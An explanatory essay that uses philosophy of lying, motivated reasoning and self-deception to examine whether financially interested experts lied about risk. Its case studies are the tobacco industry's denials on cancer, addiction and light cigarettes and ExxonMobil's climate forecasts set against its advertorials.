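# Lying about risk and sincerely believing there is little: financially interested experts from tobacco to AI

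## What separates a lie about risk from a sincere but self-serving belief?

People who make their living from a product often know more about its dangers than anyone else, but they also stand to lose the most if the public takes those dangers seriously. Their assurances are therefore well informed but hard to trust. Cigarette makers, oil companies and the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin all gave such assurances, and people still argue over how much of it was lying. People now have the same argument about artificial intelligence, though some of those who build it warn the public about its dangers themselves.

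In a hypothetical firm, four people say "we consider the risk low" about the same product. An engineer has read the failure reports and thinks the statement is false. The founder has read them too, but his fortune is in the company's shares, and he has found a reason to discount each report as it came in, so he believes what he says. A sales director knows that new test results arrived last month and has deliberately not opened the file. A press officer has no view about the risk and no curiosity about it, and would say the opposite just as readily if that suited the firm.

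The engineer practises knowing deception. He tries to mislead people by stating or implying something about a risk that he believes to be false. The founder has a sincere motivated belief, which he really holds but would not hold, or would hold less firmly, without a personal interest in its being true. The sales director practises strategic ignorance, avoiding information because knowing it would harm his interests or oblige him to act. The press officer speaks without any concern for whether the words are true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.

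| State of mind | What the evidence supports | What the speaker believes | What the speaker says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing deception (the engineer) | A serious risk, as he reads it | The risk is serious | "We consider the risk low" |
| Sincere motivated belief (the founder) | A serious risk, or no firm conclusion | The risk is low | "We consider the risk low" |
| Strategic ignorance (the sales director) | He does not know, because he left the results unread | Nothing firm; perhaps a suspicion | "We consider the risk low" |
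| Bullshit (the press officer) | It could be anything | Nothing that affects what he says | "We consider the risk low" |

The last column is the same in every row, which makes the distinction difficult to draw. The distinction matters for blame, because the engineer chose to mislead others while the founder at most let himself be misled. It also matters for proof, because a private memo can show that the engineer lied, while the founder's private memos may be as optimistic as his speeches. Finally, it matters for prevention. A penalty for lying gives the engineer a reason to stop, but the founder doesn't think he is lying, so he needs someone with the authority to check him.

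### Lying, and misleading with the truth

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the traditional one, which has four conditions. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The addressee can be the general public, so an advertisement can contain a lie.

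On the traditional definition, a statement can be a lie even if it is true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is somewhere else, so he is lying, even though the man really is in the cemetery and the guards arrest him there. By the same reasoning, the engineer lies even if the product later turns out to be harmless.

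Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* points out that a man who lies about the money in his pocket gives his victim two false beliefs, one about the pocket and one about what the liar believes. The claim about his belief is usually only implied, but the engineer's sentence, "We consider the risk low", states it outright. The engineer has therefore misreported his own opinion, whatever the actual risk. The wording is also convenient for a firm, because a later accident does not refute a report of somebody's opinion, and "low" does not commit anyone to a number.

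A speaker can also mislead without saying anything he believes false. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. A firm palters if it announces that no unit failed in its latest trial and leaves out the three earlier trials in which units did fail. Some writers count palters as lies. Sissela Bok, for example, defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states. Whether or not it counts as a lie, a palter about risk is knowing deception, because the speaker implies what he believes to be false.

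Deception is broader than lying in other ways too. On the traditional view, a person can deceive by staying silent but can't lie that way, unless the silence is an agreed signal. He can hide part of a newspaper so that someone else never learns of an earthquake. He can also deceive by maintaining a false belief that the other person would otherwise have given up. This last case fits companies rather well. Customers mostly assume that what they buy is safe, so a company that wants to mislead them usually only has to maintain that belief.

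None of this applies to the founder, because he is sincere. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* argues that every reasonable definition of lying requires the speaker to be insincere. If the founder did something wrong, he did it earlier, when he formed the belief.

### Believing what pays

A classic example of a sincere but self-serving belief is the shipowner in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. The owner is about to send a ship full of emigrants across the ocean. He dismisses his suspicions about its builders, sincerely comes to believe it is seaworthy, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford accepts that the belief is sincere but still holds the owner guilty of the deaths, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The Marginalian (2017) recounts a variation in which the ship arrives safely.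 Clifford considers the owner just as guilty in that case, only "not found out".

The two endings help distinguish three things that people tend to confuse. The owner is sincere if he says what he believes, reasonable if his evidence supports that belief, and right if the ship is sound. He can be sincere but unreasonable, and his belief can be true even if it serves his interests, since the owner of a sound ship profits just as much from thinking it sound. Showing that a man gains from a belief therefore does not show that the belief is wrong. It does not even show that the gain produced the belief, because he may have invested in the ship after inspecting it and liking what he saw.

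People cannot simply decide to believe that a ship is sound, but an interest in its being sound can affect how they reason about it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the psychological research and distinguished accuracy goals, where a reasoner wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where he wants a particular answer. Kunda argues that directional goals work through ordinary thinking. The reasoner searches his memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion he wants, builds a case he thinks would persuade a neutral observer, and does not notice that he has drawn on only part of what he knows.

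Kunda suggested that wanting to believe something may only affect which question people ask themselves. People who test an idea tend to look for instances that fit it, even when they have no stake in the answer. If the founder asks himself "is there an innocent explanation for this failure?", he will usually find one, whereas asking "is this the failure that sinks us?" would have brought up other memories. Kunda acknowledged that the evidence for biased memory search was mostly indirect and called her case "by no means ironclad". *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) examines three questions that were still open in the field thirty-five years later. Experiments are needed to show how much money in particular changes what people believe.

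In her account, though, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a respectable case for it, and strong contrary arguments often force them to give way. Mixed or early evidence leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning. As the evidence of risk gets stronger, sincere belief becomes a less likely explanation of what the founder says.

Self-deception is a narrower idea. *Self-Deception* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the older view, which treats it as lying to oneself, and the two puzzles that this view runs into. The self-deceiver would have to believe a thing and its opposite at once, and he would have to fall for a trick that he knew he was playing. Many philosophers now drop the trick. Alfred Mele's widely discussed account gives conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception:

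- The belief is false.
- The person handles the relevant data in a way that his motives bias, and this handling produces the belief.
- The data he has support the opposite conclusion better.
- He consciously thinks there is a significant chance that he is wrong.
- He reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and is mistaken in thinking that this reasoning is properly directed.

Motivated reasoning is a process that can end in a true or harmless belief. Self-deception is one bad result of it. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) gives the example of a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm is failing, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan on that basis. Sincere motivated belief is a wider category than self-deception, since it includes the shipowner whose ship happens to be sound.

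Philosophers disagree about how much of the truth a self-deceiver knows. The encyclopedia's test case is a cancer specialist, Dr. Androvna, who believes she does not have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters. Some philosophers conclude from the will that she knows she has cancer. Mele replies that a suspicion would explain it just as well. Similarly, if an executive praised a product in public but quietly kept it away from his own children, his conduct alone would not show whether he knew it was dangerous or only suspected it.

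Mele's account also helps to explain why a strong wish biases some beliefs and not others. The bias depends on how much each possible mistake would harm the person making it. The encyclopedia's example is Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. Wrongly believing that the farmers are treated fairly would do him little harm, so he needs a lot of evidence to change his mind. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, where he would lose credibility over such an error, he would be much more alert to signs of exploitation, even though he liked the chocolate just as much. The founder is in Josh's original position. He would lose the company by wrongly concluding that his product is dangerous, whereas customers would suffer most of the harm if he wrongly concluded that it was safe, at least until they sued.

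The same weighing of possible errors can also push people towards alarm. Someone who fears a house fire comes to believe that he left the stove on, because if he is wrong, he only makes a needless trip to the kitchen. Philosophers call this twisted self-deception because the belief is unwelcome. Dana Nelkin explains it by arguing that a person can want to hold a belief without wanting it to be true. That is a fairly good description of a consultant who sells safety audits, or a campaigner whose donations rise with public fear. Neither wants the disaster, but both benefit if they and others expect it. A person's interest in the answer is therefore a reason to check his evidence, whether he calls the risk high or low.

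### Not looking and not caring

Unlike the founder, the sales director could truthfully say that he chose not to open the file. The philosopher Richard Holton describes a person who readily admits to ignoring certain data because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. Holton calls her willfully ignorant, not self-deceived, because she is not mistaken about her own mind. A self-deceiver would deny having ignored anything. The distinction is not sharp, though. The encyclopedia's example of a self-deceiver is a student, Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results or opens her teacher's emails. A director who at first chooses not to open the file may come to believe that it contained nothing important.

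On the traditional definition, he is not lying in the meantime, because he does not believe the risk to be high. But he is hardly honest either, since "We consider the risk low" suggests that someone has assessed it. The philosopher Thomas Carson's wider definition of deception covers his case more directly. Suppose that Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Carson counts that as deception, because Michael intentionally gave her a false belief that he did not himself think true. Not everyone accepts this wider definition. Courts have dealt with part of the problem through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as having known a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it.

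Frankfurt argues that a liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is steering people away from it. A bullshitter, like the press officer, need not know the truth or avoid it. He hides the fact that the truth of his statements is not his main concern. The New Republic's *On Bullshit*, a review of Frankfurt's essay, observes that he is therefore a liar after all, about his own indifference. The press officer's statement may be perfectly accurate, but a listener would still learn nothing about the product from it.

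Frankfurt finds some of the purest examples of bullshit in advertising and public relations, and he says people produce it whenever they have to speak about more than they know. A spokesman for a new product whose hazards nobody has measured routinely has to do this. An engineer who lies about bad results knows what they are and will probably word his statements carefully to avoid them, while the spokesman will say the same thing whether the results are good or bad.

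### When the speaker is a company

So far "we" has meant one person, but the sentence usually comes from a firm, and then it is unclear whose belief should count. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, uses the oil company BP as an example. If BP lied when it said that the dispersants it used on an oil spill were safe, then BP must have believed that they were unsafe, which raises the question of what it means for BP to believe something.

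On one well-known account, a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as the group's position. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenges this account with an invented case on Oxford University Press's blog. In it, every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris believes that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be the opposite, and they print it in the company's advertising. On the joint acceptance account, the company now believes that smoking is harmless, so its advertisements are sincere. Lackey concludes that the account must be wrong, because this is about as clear a corporate lie as anyone could construct. In *Group Belief* (2020) she extends the objection to any theory that lets members adopt a group belief at will, because lies and bullshit would then count as group beliefs.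 In a review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Dunn points out that anyone who says Philip Morris lied has to accept that groups have beliefs.

Counting how many people inside a firm believe a claim does not help much in deciding whether the firm is lying when those people know different things, as they usually do. The biologist Robert Trivers used NASA as his example of an organisation that deceived itself. NASA had strong incentives to say that the O-rings, the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets, posed little risk. Its safety unit mishandled data suggesting that the seals were unsafe at certain temperatures, and the shuttle Challenger was lost. Some people inside NASA did not share the official belief, but the decision-makers gave them and their evidence a biased hearing.

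A company could mislead the public without anyone clearly lying. For example, a toxicologist reports a worrying result, and her manager, who would like it to go away, honestly summarises it as inconclusive. A lawyer keeps the summary off the board's agenda. A spokeswoman who has never heard of the toxicologist then sincerely tells the public that the company considers the risk low.

A person can also move from sincere belief to lying. A founder may start out with an honest hope, get bad results, stop believing, and keep using the sentence because investors expect it. He is then deceiving them, even though his wording hasn't changed. Belief can also recover after it falls. Philosophers who treat self-deception as shifting degrees of belief describe a husband whose trust in his wife collapses when he meets threatening evidence, then returns as he dwells on signs of her love, until he is more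 confident than his evidence allows. Some people even come to believe their own deceptions. The encyclopedia describes an official who destroys the records of her own wrongdoing and plants false ones, and a year later has forgotten doing it and believes the false records. Anyone accusing a company of lying therefore has to establish who had seen which results by the day the sentence went out, and whether any of those people helped write it.

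## What did tobacco companies know while they denied the danger?

Outsiders can often tell who in the American cigarette industry had seen which results, because they can now read the companies' private papers. Some of the papers leaked, and in July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed a series of studies of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. According to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced the series, the documents came from an anonymous source, from Congress and from the private papers of a former officer of the parent company.

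Lawsuits brought out many more. In 1999 the US government sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies under a racketeering law, accusing them of a decades-long conspiracy to deceive the public. The trial began in 2004, lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. The appeal judges, in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), went through much of what the companies had written privately and what they had told the public:

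| Subject | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Scientists at R.J. Reynolds call the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later, a Reynolds advertisement calls the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
| Pregnancy | 1969: Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, gives the company's president, Joseph Cullman, information about the risk | 1971: Cullman denies on television that cigarettes endanger pregnant women or their infants |
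| Addiction | 1963: Brown & Williamson's general counsel calls nicotine addictive | 1982: the Tobacco Institute, a trade body, likens the attachment to smoking to a fondness for tennis, candy or hamburgers |
| Addiction | 1974: a Philip Morris scientist tells the president that "habit" does not adequately explain smoking | 1997: Philip Morris's chief executive compares cigarettes to Gummi Bears |
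| "Light" cigarettes | 1978: a British American Tobacco memo notes that most habitual smokers make up for a weaker cigarette | The companies promote low-tar brands to worried smokers as less harmful |

Cullman is the only person in the table who both received the information and made the denial. In the other rows, one person wrote the memo and someone else spoke to the public, sometimes decades later. A contradiction between a company's internal memos and its public statements is damning for the company, but it does not by itself show that the speaker was lying.

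### Cancer and the "open question"

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to public alarm about smoking, according to CNNMoney (2006). They hired a public relations firm, whose planning memo records their agreement not to advertise any brand as less likely to cause "you-know-what". On 4 January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it the companies maintained that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, that their products did not damage health, and that scientists should study the question further. They set up a research committee the same year. The review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits the publicist John W. Hill with persuading them that supporting science and using it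 to create doubt was better than shunning it.

The case for calling the Frank Statement a lie on the day it appeared is weaker than its reputation suggests. The phrase "you-know-what" shows that the planners thought cancer could ruin their business, but they could have thought so without believing that cigarettes caused it. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the trial judge, Gladys Kessler, accepted that scientists reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964. She also found that the companies recognised a link between smoking and disease in internal documents from the period while denying it in their joint campaign. But someone could recognise a link and still honestly call it unproven. The flat assurance that cigarettes were not injurious is harder to defend, since nobody had shown that either.

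The companies kept to this position for more than forty years, even as the evidence changed. Kessler treated the 1964 report of the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, as marking a scientific consensus that smoking causes disease. After that, someone could sincerely say "not proven" only if they had some reason to reject the consensus, and the people inside the companies do not seem to have had one. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years from 1976, testified that he never spoke to a company scientist who said smoking didn't cause disease. The executives he dealt with did not dispute the science and talked about how the company should respond to it. The company had hired him to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an implicit admission that the cigarettes already on sale were hazardous.

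Farone was giving evidence against his former employer, but the judge found him credible, and the documents support his testimony. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations for the Tobacco Institute, warned its president in writing that their "basic position" might be "subject to a finding" that they were making false or misleading statements to sell cigarettes. He was worried about whether the industry's statements were true. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo that described doubt as the company's product is far more famous, but it proves less because it shows what its author wanted smokers to think. Someone who honestly considered the science unsettled could also have written it.

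### Addiction

Addison Yeaman, the general counsel in the table, wrote in his confidential 1963 memo that Brown & Williamson was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". According to *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), another of the medical journal's studies, officials at the company and its parent wrote explicitly about nicotine addiction early in the period from 1962 to 1984. Throughout those years, employees regarded nicotine as the reason people used tobacco. Philip Morris's papers are similar. In 1981, one of its executives wrote in an article that the body "builds up a requirement" for cigarettes. Several industry lawyers expressed dismay that the article had been published, but none of them disagreed with it.

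The companies answered that they had known nothing about nicotine that had not already been published. Their witness on this point was Peter Rowell, a nicotine pharmacologist at the University of Louisville, whose testimony appears in *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*. He and a colleague had read more than 1,000 published articles at the request of an industry lawyer, and he then compared the companies' internal research with that literature.

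One of Rowell's main examples from the years before 1964 was the research that British American Tobacco commissioned from the Battelle institute in Geneva. In Project Hippo, Battelle's researchers gave nicotine to rats and measured its effects on stress hormones, urine and body weight. They also tried and failed to explain biochemically how it acts on the brain. In Project Mad Hatter, they found that smokers who inhale absorb more than 70 percent of the nicotine they draw into their mouths, and that it reaches the blood almost as fast as an injection into a vein. Rowell testified that other scientists had already published comparable results, and that two experts at the British industry's own research council had judged the work too flawed to publish.

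Outside researchers had also called smoking an addiction. Rowell cited an old article in *The Lancet* whose author had injected 35 volunteers with nicotine and compared smokers' attitude to tobacco with addicts' attitude to their drug. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London reported that most doctors shared the widespread belief that smoking was or could become addictive.

Rowell had earned about $175,000 from tobacco litigation by the end of 2004, so he had a financial interest. If he was right about the literature, his evidence would clear the companies of hiding a discovery about nicotine, but it would also make it harder for them to claim that they had never had reason to think it addictive. The trial judge found that the companies had recognised that nicotine was addictive decades before the scientific community did. Rowell's citations are a fair objection to that finding,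 but the fraud case did not depend on the companies having known first. When they tried the same argument about secondhand smoke, the D.C. Circuit pointed out that what mattered was whether they knew their own statements were false, regardless of who else knew.

Rowell also set aside most of the internal documents, reasoning that they recorded opinions and hypotheses and contained no sound experiments. That is sensible for a history of pharmacology, but it discards evidence of what people believed, which is needed to judge whether they lied. Yeaman was a lawyer and his memo has no scientific value, but it is very good evidence of what he thought.

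The companies' other defence was that scientists had broadened the meaning of "addiction" over the years, while the companies had kept to the older, narrower one. This defence has some merit. The pharmacologist Maurice Seevers, who later sat on the committee behind the 1964 report, argued in 1962 that calling nicotine addictive had no basis in scientific fact. The Surgeon General did not publish a report on nicotine addiction until 1988. An executive who used the word as Seevers did could have sincerely said that cigarettes were not addictive.

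In 1988 the Tobacco Institute said nobody had shown that giving up smoking felt any different from the frustration of giving up any other habit. Anyone who believed this, or the comparisons with hamburgers and Gummi Bears, would have expected to quit easily. Philip Morris's top management had learned in 1985 that most smokers wished they did not smoke. Whatever "addiction" meant, these statements were at best literally true but misleading, because they gave smokers a false idea of how hard it was to quit. Some industry representatives also testified that nicotine did not cause "addiction or dependence", and a narrow definition of addiction does not excuse denying dependence.

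*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) describes Philip Morris as the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, in 2000. Six years later, Judge Kessler wrote in a heading of her ruling that the defendants were still denying it (reproduced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*). The heading covers the defendants as a group, so it doesn't reliably show what any one company was saying by then.

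### "Light" cigarettes and secondhand smoke

Smokers of light cigarettes tend to make up for the lower nicotine, an effect researchers call compensation. A smoker who is used to a certain amount of nicotine and switches to a weaker brand will take more puffs, inhale more deeply, or cover the ventilation holes in the filter with fingers or lips. This raises the intake of tar as well as nicotine, so the supposed health benefit disappears. According to the evidence that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, the companies for some time understood compensation better than public health experts or regulators did. Farone testified that his colleagues and supervisors at Philip Morris tried to restrict any public acknowledgement of it. Rowell could not help the companies on this point, because their lawyers had not asked him to address compensation.

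On appeal, the companies compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that everyone understands that eating more of them means eating more fat. The judges replied that people know how many cookies they have eaten, whereas smokers compensate for the weaker cigarettes largely without noticing. The trial judge had also found that some light brands had higher tar ratings than regular brands from the same company.

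This is probably the clearest knowing deception in the record. The claim was specific, company researchers had studied the effect that made it false, and the customers most likely to rely on it were worried about their health or thinking of quitting.

The companies said their statements about secondhand smoke were good-faith opinions on a question on which scientists reached no consensus until 1986. That defence might be fair for some of the statements, but it does not cover what the Tobacco Institute said about a 1981 study that linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. The Institute claimed in advertisements and press releases that the study contained a statistical error. The trial judge found, based on reports from the industry's own consultants, that the Institute knew at the time that the study was correct and contained no such error. The companies did not contest that finding on appeal.

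### The verdict and the corrective statements

In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers, which included false denials about disease and addiction and false claims about light cigarettes. However, she found no proof that they had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling, but it ordered the trade bodies dismissed from the case and sent four points about the remedies back to her. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the U.S. *Surgeon General's Report*.

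Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections on five subjects, which *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* lists: the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, the lack of any significant benefit from light and low-tar brands, the design of cigarettes to boost nicotine delivery, and secondhand smoke. The first corrections ran on television and in newspapers in November 2017, eleven years after the order. Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge's opinion in the government's RICO litigation* quotes her complaint that the stalling was "a waste of precious time, energy, and money for all concerned". A later order required signs in about 200,000 shops from October 2023 through June 2025, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Because the corrections were court-ordered, they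 reveal little about what company leaders now believe.

### Which executives were lying?

Kessler relied mostly on executives' positions to infer what they knew. She thought it absurd that chief executives and heads of research could have been unaware of results that shaped their companies' products and advertising. The D.C. Circuit accepted the inference and added that the executives had at least recklessly disregarded whether their statements were true, which was enough for fraud. Recklessness doesn't prove that each of them lied, because a reckless speaker may have no settled belief, like the press officer who would say anything, or may have deliberately avoided forming one.

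*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* gives another argument that Brown & Williamson's denials were insincere. The company's lawyers steered scientists away from certain research, and a company that truly doubted that smoking was dangerous should have had nothing to fear from new results. The lawyers' steering does show that somebody expected bad news, but a person who only suspected that smoking was dangerous would have avoided the research too.

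On appeal, the companies argued that their denials could not have affected smokers, because the scientific consensus was so widely known that nobody would have believed them. Lawyers can make arguments that conflict with their client's other claims, but the executives presumably knew of the consensus too, so this argument does not make their sincerity more plausible. On Kunda's account, even people who want to believe something need a respectable case for it, and by the 1980s the case that cigarettes were harmless was very weak.

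Among named individuals, the evidence is strongest against Cullman. The trial judge treated his 1971 interview as direct evidence of a knowing falsehood, because Wakeham had told him otherwise two years earlier. A lie is the more likely explanation, since nothing in the appeal ruling suggests that Cullman had a reason to think Wakeham was wrong. But this evidence proves only what Cullman had heard, and he might have talked himself out of believing it. Kloepfer clearly doubted that the Tobacco Institute's position was honest, and if he went on promoting it he was at least reckless. The presidents who met in 1953 are harder to judge, because the scientific evidence was newer then and no memo from that year quoted in the ruling records what any of them privately thought about cancer.

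The tobacco executives most famously suspected of lying are the heads of the cigarette companies who testified before Congress in 1994. They swore that they believed nicotine was not addictive, so each man was testifying about his own belief. In its racketeering case against the companies, the government used the televised testimony of six of these executives to support its allegations about nicotine. Judge Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia excluded six instances of testimony to Congress from the racketeering acts because the First Amendment protects attempts to influence the government. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether she was right. The companies' liability therefore did not rest on anything their executives had told Congress.

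A prosecutor would have needed evidence of what one of the six believed in 1994 to prove that he committed perjury. Yeaman's memo was thirty-one years old by then. A Reynolds research report of 1991 acknowledged that "[w]e are basically in the nicotine business", but that sentence did not call nicotine addictive, and the report does not show that the company's head had read it. The evidence is strongest against the head of Philip Morris, since Farone testified that executives there widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking. Even he could have been using Seevers's definition. The companies had been misleading smokers about addiction for years, but whether each of these men also lied about his own belief remains unproved.

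## What did oil companies know about warming, and who in them knew it?

Exxon scientists began warning the company's managers about global warming in 1977. They put some of their forecasts in confidential memos and published others in scientific journals, so Exxon did not keep the danger entirely secret. Its critics accuse it of telling newspaper readers that the science was too uncertain to act on while its own scientists were helping to establish that science.

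*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest American trade body, has been aware of possible warming since at least the 1950s, and Shell since at least the 1980s. The largest public collection of warming forecasts comes from Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. Journalists uncovered many of Exxon's internal papers in 2015.

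### How good were the forecasts?

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for projections of future temperature. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16, usually with university colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

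The authors compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. A projection was consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. They also gave it a skill score, which compares its error with the error of simply assuming that the temperature would never change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

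A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero.

A forecast can also be right by luck, for instance if it overestimates emissions and underestimates their effect. The researchers therefore repeated both tests on warming per unit of radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. This gives the warming that a projection implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide, whatever emissions it assumed.

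A 1982 briefing on the greenhouse effect, which Exxon marked as proprietary and circulated widely among its managers, included a projection that Exxon's scientists seem to have produced without outside help. In that projection, the world is 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air than with 450. That increase in carbon dioxide adds a forcing of 5.35 × ln(600/450), or about 1.54 watts per square metre, and a doubling adds 3.7. The projection therefore implies about 1.3 × 3.7 ÷ 1.54 = 3.1°C of warming per doubling, the top of the briefing's best-estimate range of 1.3 to 3.1°C.

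This projection has a skill score of 82% (range 61 to 92%) against the temperatures of 1982 to 2019, meaning its error was less than a fifth of the error from assuming no warming. It narrowly failed the consistency test, partly because it had no uncertainty range, which left less margin for error. Its score drops to 37% (range 1 to 68%) on the test that accounts for forcing, so some of its success may have been luck.

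The projections as a group did about as well as those of independent scientists:

| | 16 company projections | 18 academic and government projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill, temperature over time | 67 ± 7% | 69% |
| Average skill, allowing for forcing | 67 ± 9% | 69% |

Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections were consistent with what happened, depending on the test and on whether several scenarios from one graph count separately. Projections from its scientists' own models had slightly higher average skill, at 72 ± 6% and 75 ± 5%. The worst projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming, and its skill score was below zero when forcing was taken into account.

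These scores show that the forecasts were good, but nobody at Exxon could have known that in 1982. For judging honesty, it matters more that the forecasts agreed with mainstream science at the time and that their uncertainty, about ±21%, excluded zero warming. In eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, the scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would be detectable against natural variation. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The 1982 briefing said there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet and that detection was unlikely before 1995. An Exxon manager could therefore honestly express doubt in 1982, but his own scientists had told him roughly how long that doubt would last. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

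### What the advertisements said

For years, Mobil and later ExxonMobil bought space on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for advertisements written like editorials, known as advertorials. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 36 of these with the companies' other documents. They coded each of 187 documents according to whether it acknowledged or doubted that warming was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that anyone could solve it. On the first question, the documents that took a position divided as follows:

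| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged real, human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertorials that took a position expressed doubt. Nearly two-thirds of all the advertorials expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. One author coded all the documents, and both authors independently coded a sample of 36, agreeing at least 89% of the time on each question. This agreement is a fairly good check on carelessness but a weaker check on bias, because both coders were testing their own suspicion.

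The 80% figure for internal documents depends on a generous rule. Supran and Oreskes did not count doubt about whether warming was happening in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubt about human causes in documents up to 1995, because the IPCC reached its conclusions on those questions in those years. Without that rule, 17% of the internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 61% mix acknowledgement with doubt, and 22% express only doubt. The rule is reasonable, since otherwise a scientist who correctly wrote in 1982 that nobody had yet detected warming would count as a doubter. But the memos were more cautious than the 80% figure implies. They typically said that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet and that a lot remained uncertain, while the advertorials mostly repeated the point about uncertainty.

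Much of this was misleading without being strictly false. In 2000, an ExxonMobil advertorial called "Unsettled Science" printed a graph of past sea temperatures that emphasised natural variation. The data were genuine but came from the Sargasso Sea, in the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, who had produced the data, called the company's use of them "very misleading" because they did not represent the whole planet and had no bearing on human-caused warming. If whoever chose the graph understood this, the advertorial was a palter, a deliberate use of true information to mislead.

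### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil responded to the original accusations by publishing some of the internal memos and a list of its scientists' papers. It accused the journalists of cherry-picking and invited people to read the documents. The list answers the charge that the company suppressed its research, and Supran and Oreskes agree that it didn't suppress it. But the list is a weak answer to the charge of misleading the public, because few newspaper readers would see those papers. Half of the peer-reviewed ones had 21 citations or fewer, whereas the advertorials reached millions.

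Vijay Swarup, a company vice president, later objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. He also cited a negative review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis specialist at Cleveland State University. Supran and Oreskes responded in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020).

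Supran and Oreskes answered the first objection in an addendum that extended their search to 1,448 advertorials. Most of the companies' advertorials were about other subjects. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, 72% expressed doubt, which is lower than the original 81% but supports the same conclusion.

The objection about the two companies is more serious. Before the 1999 merger, the advertorials were Mobil's, while nearly all the private memos came from Exxon. For example, a 1996 Mobil advertorial claimed that particles from burning fuel offset the warming. The 2017 study contrasts it with a 1985 report in which Exxon scientists found that idea unconvincing, but Exxon's report doesn't show whether Mobil believed its advertorial.

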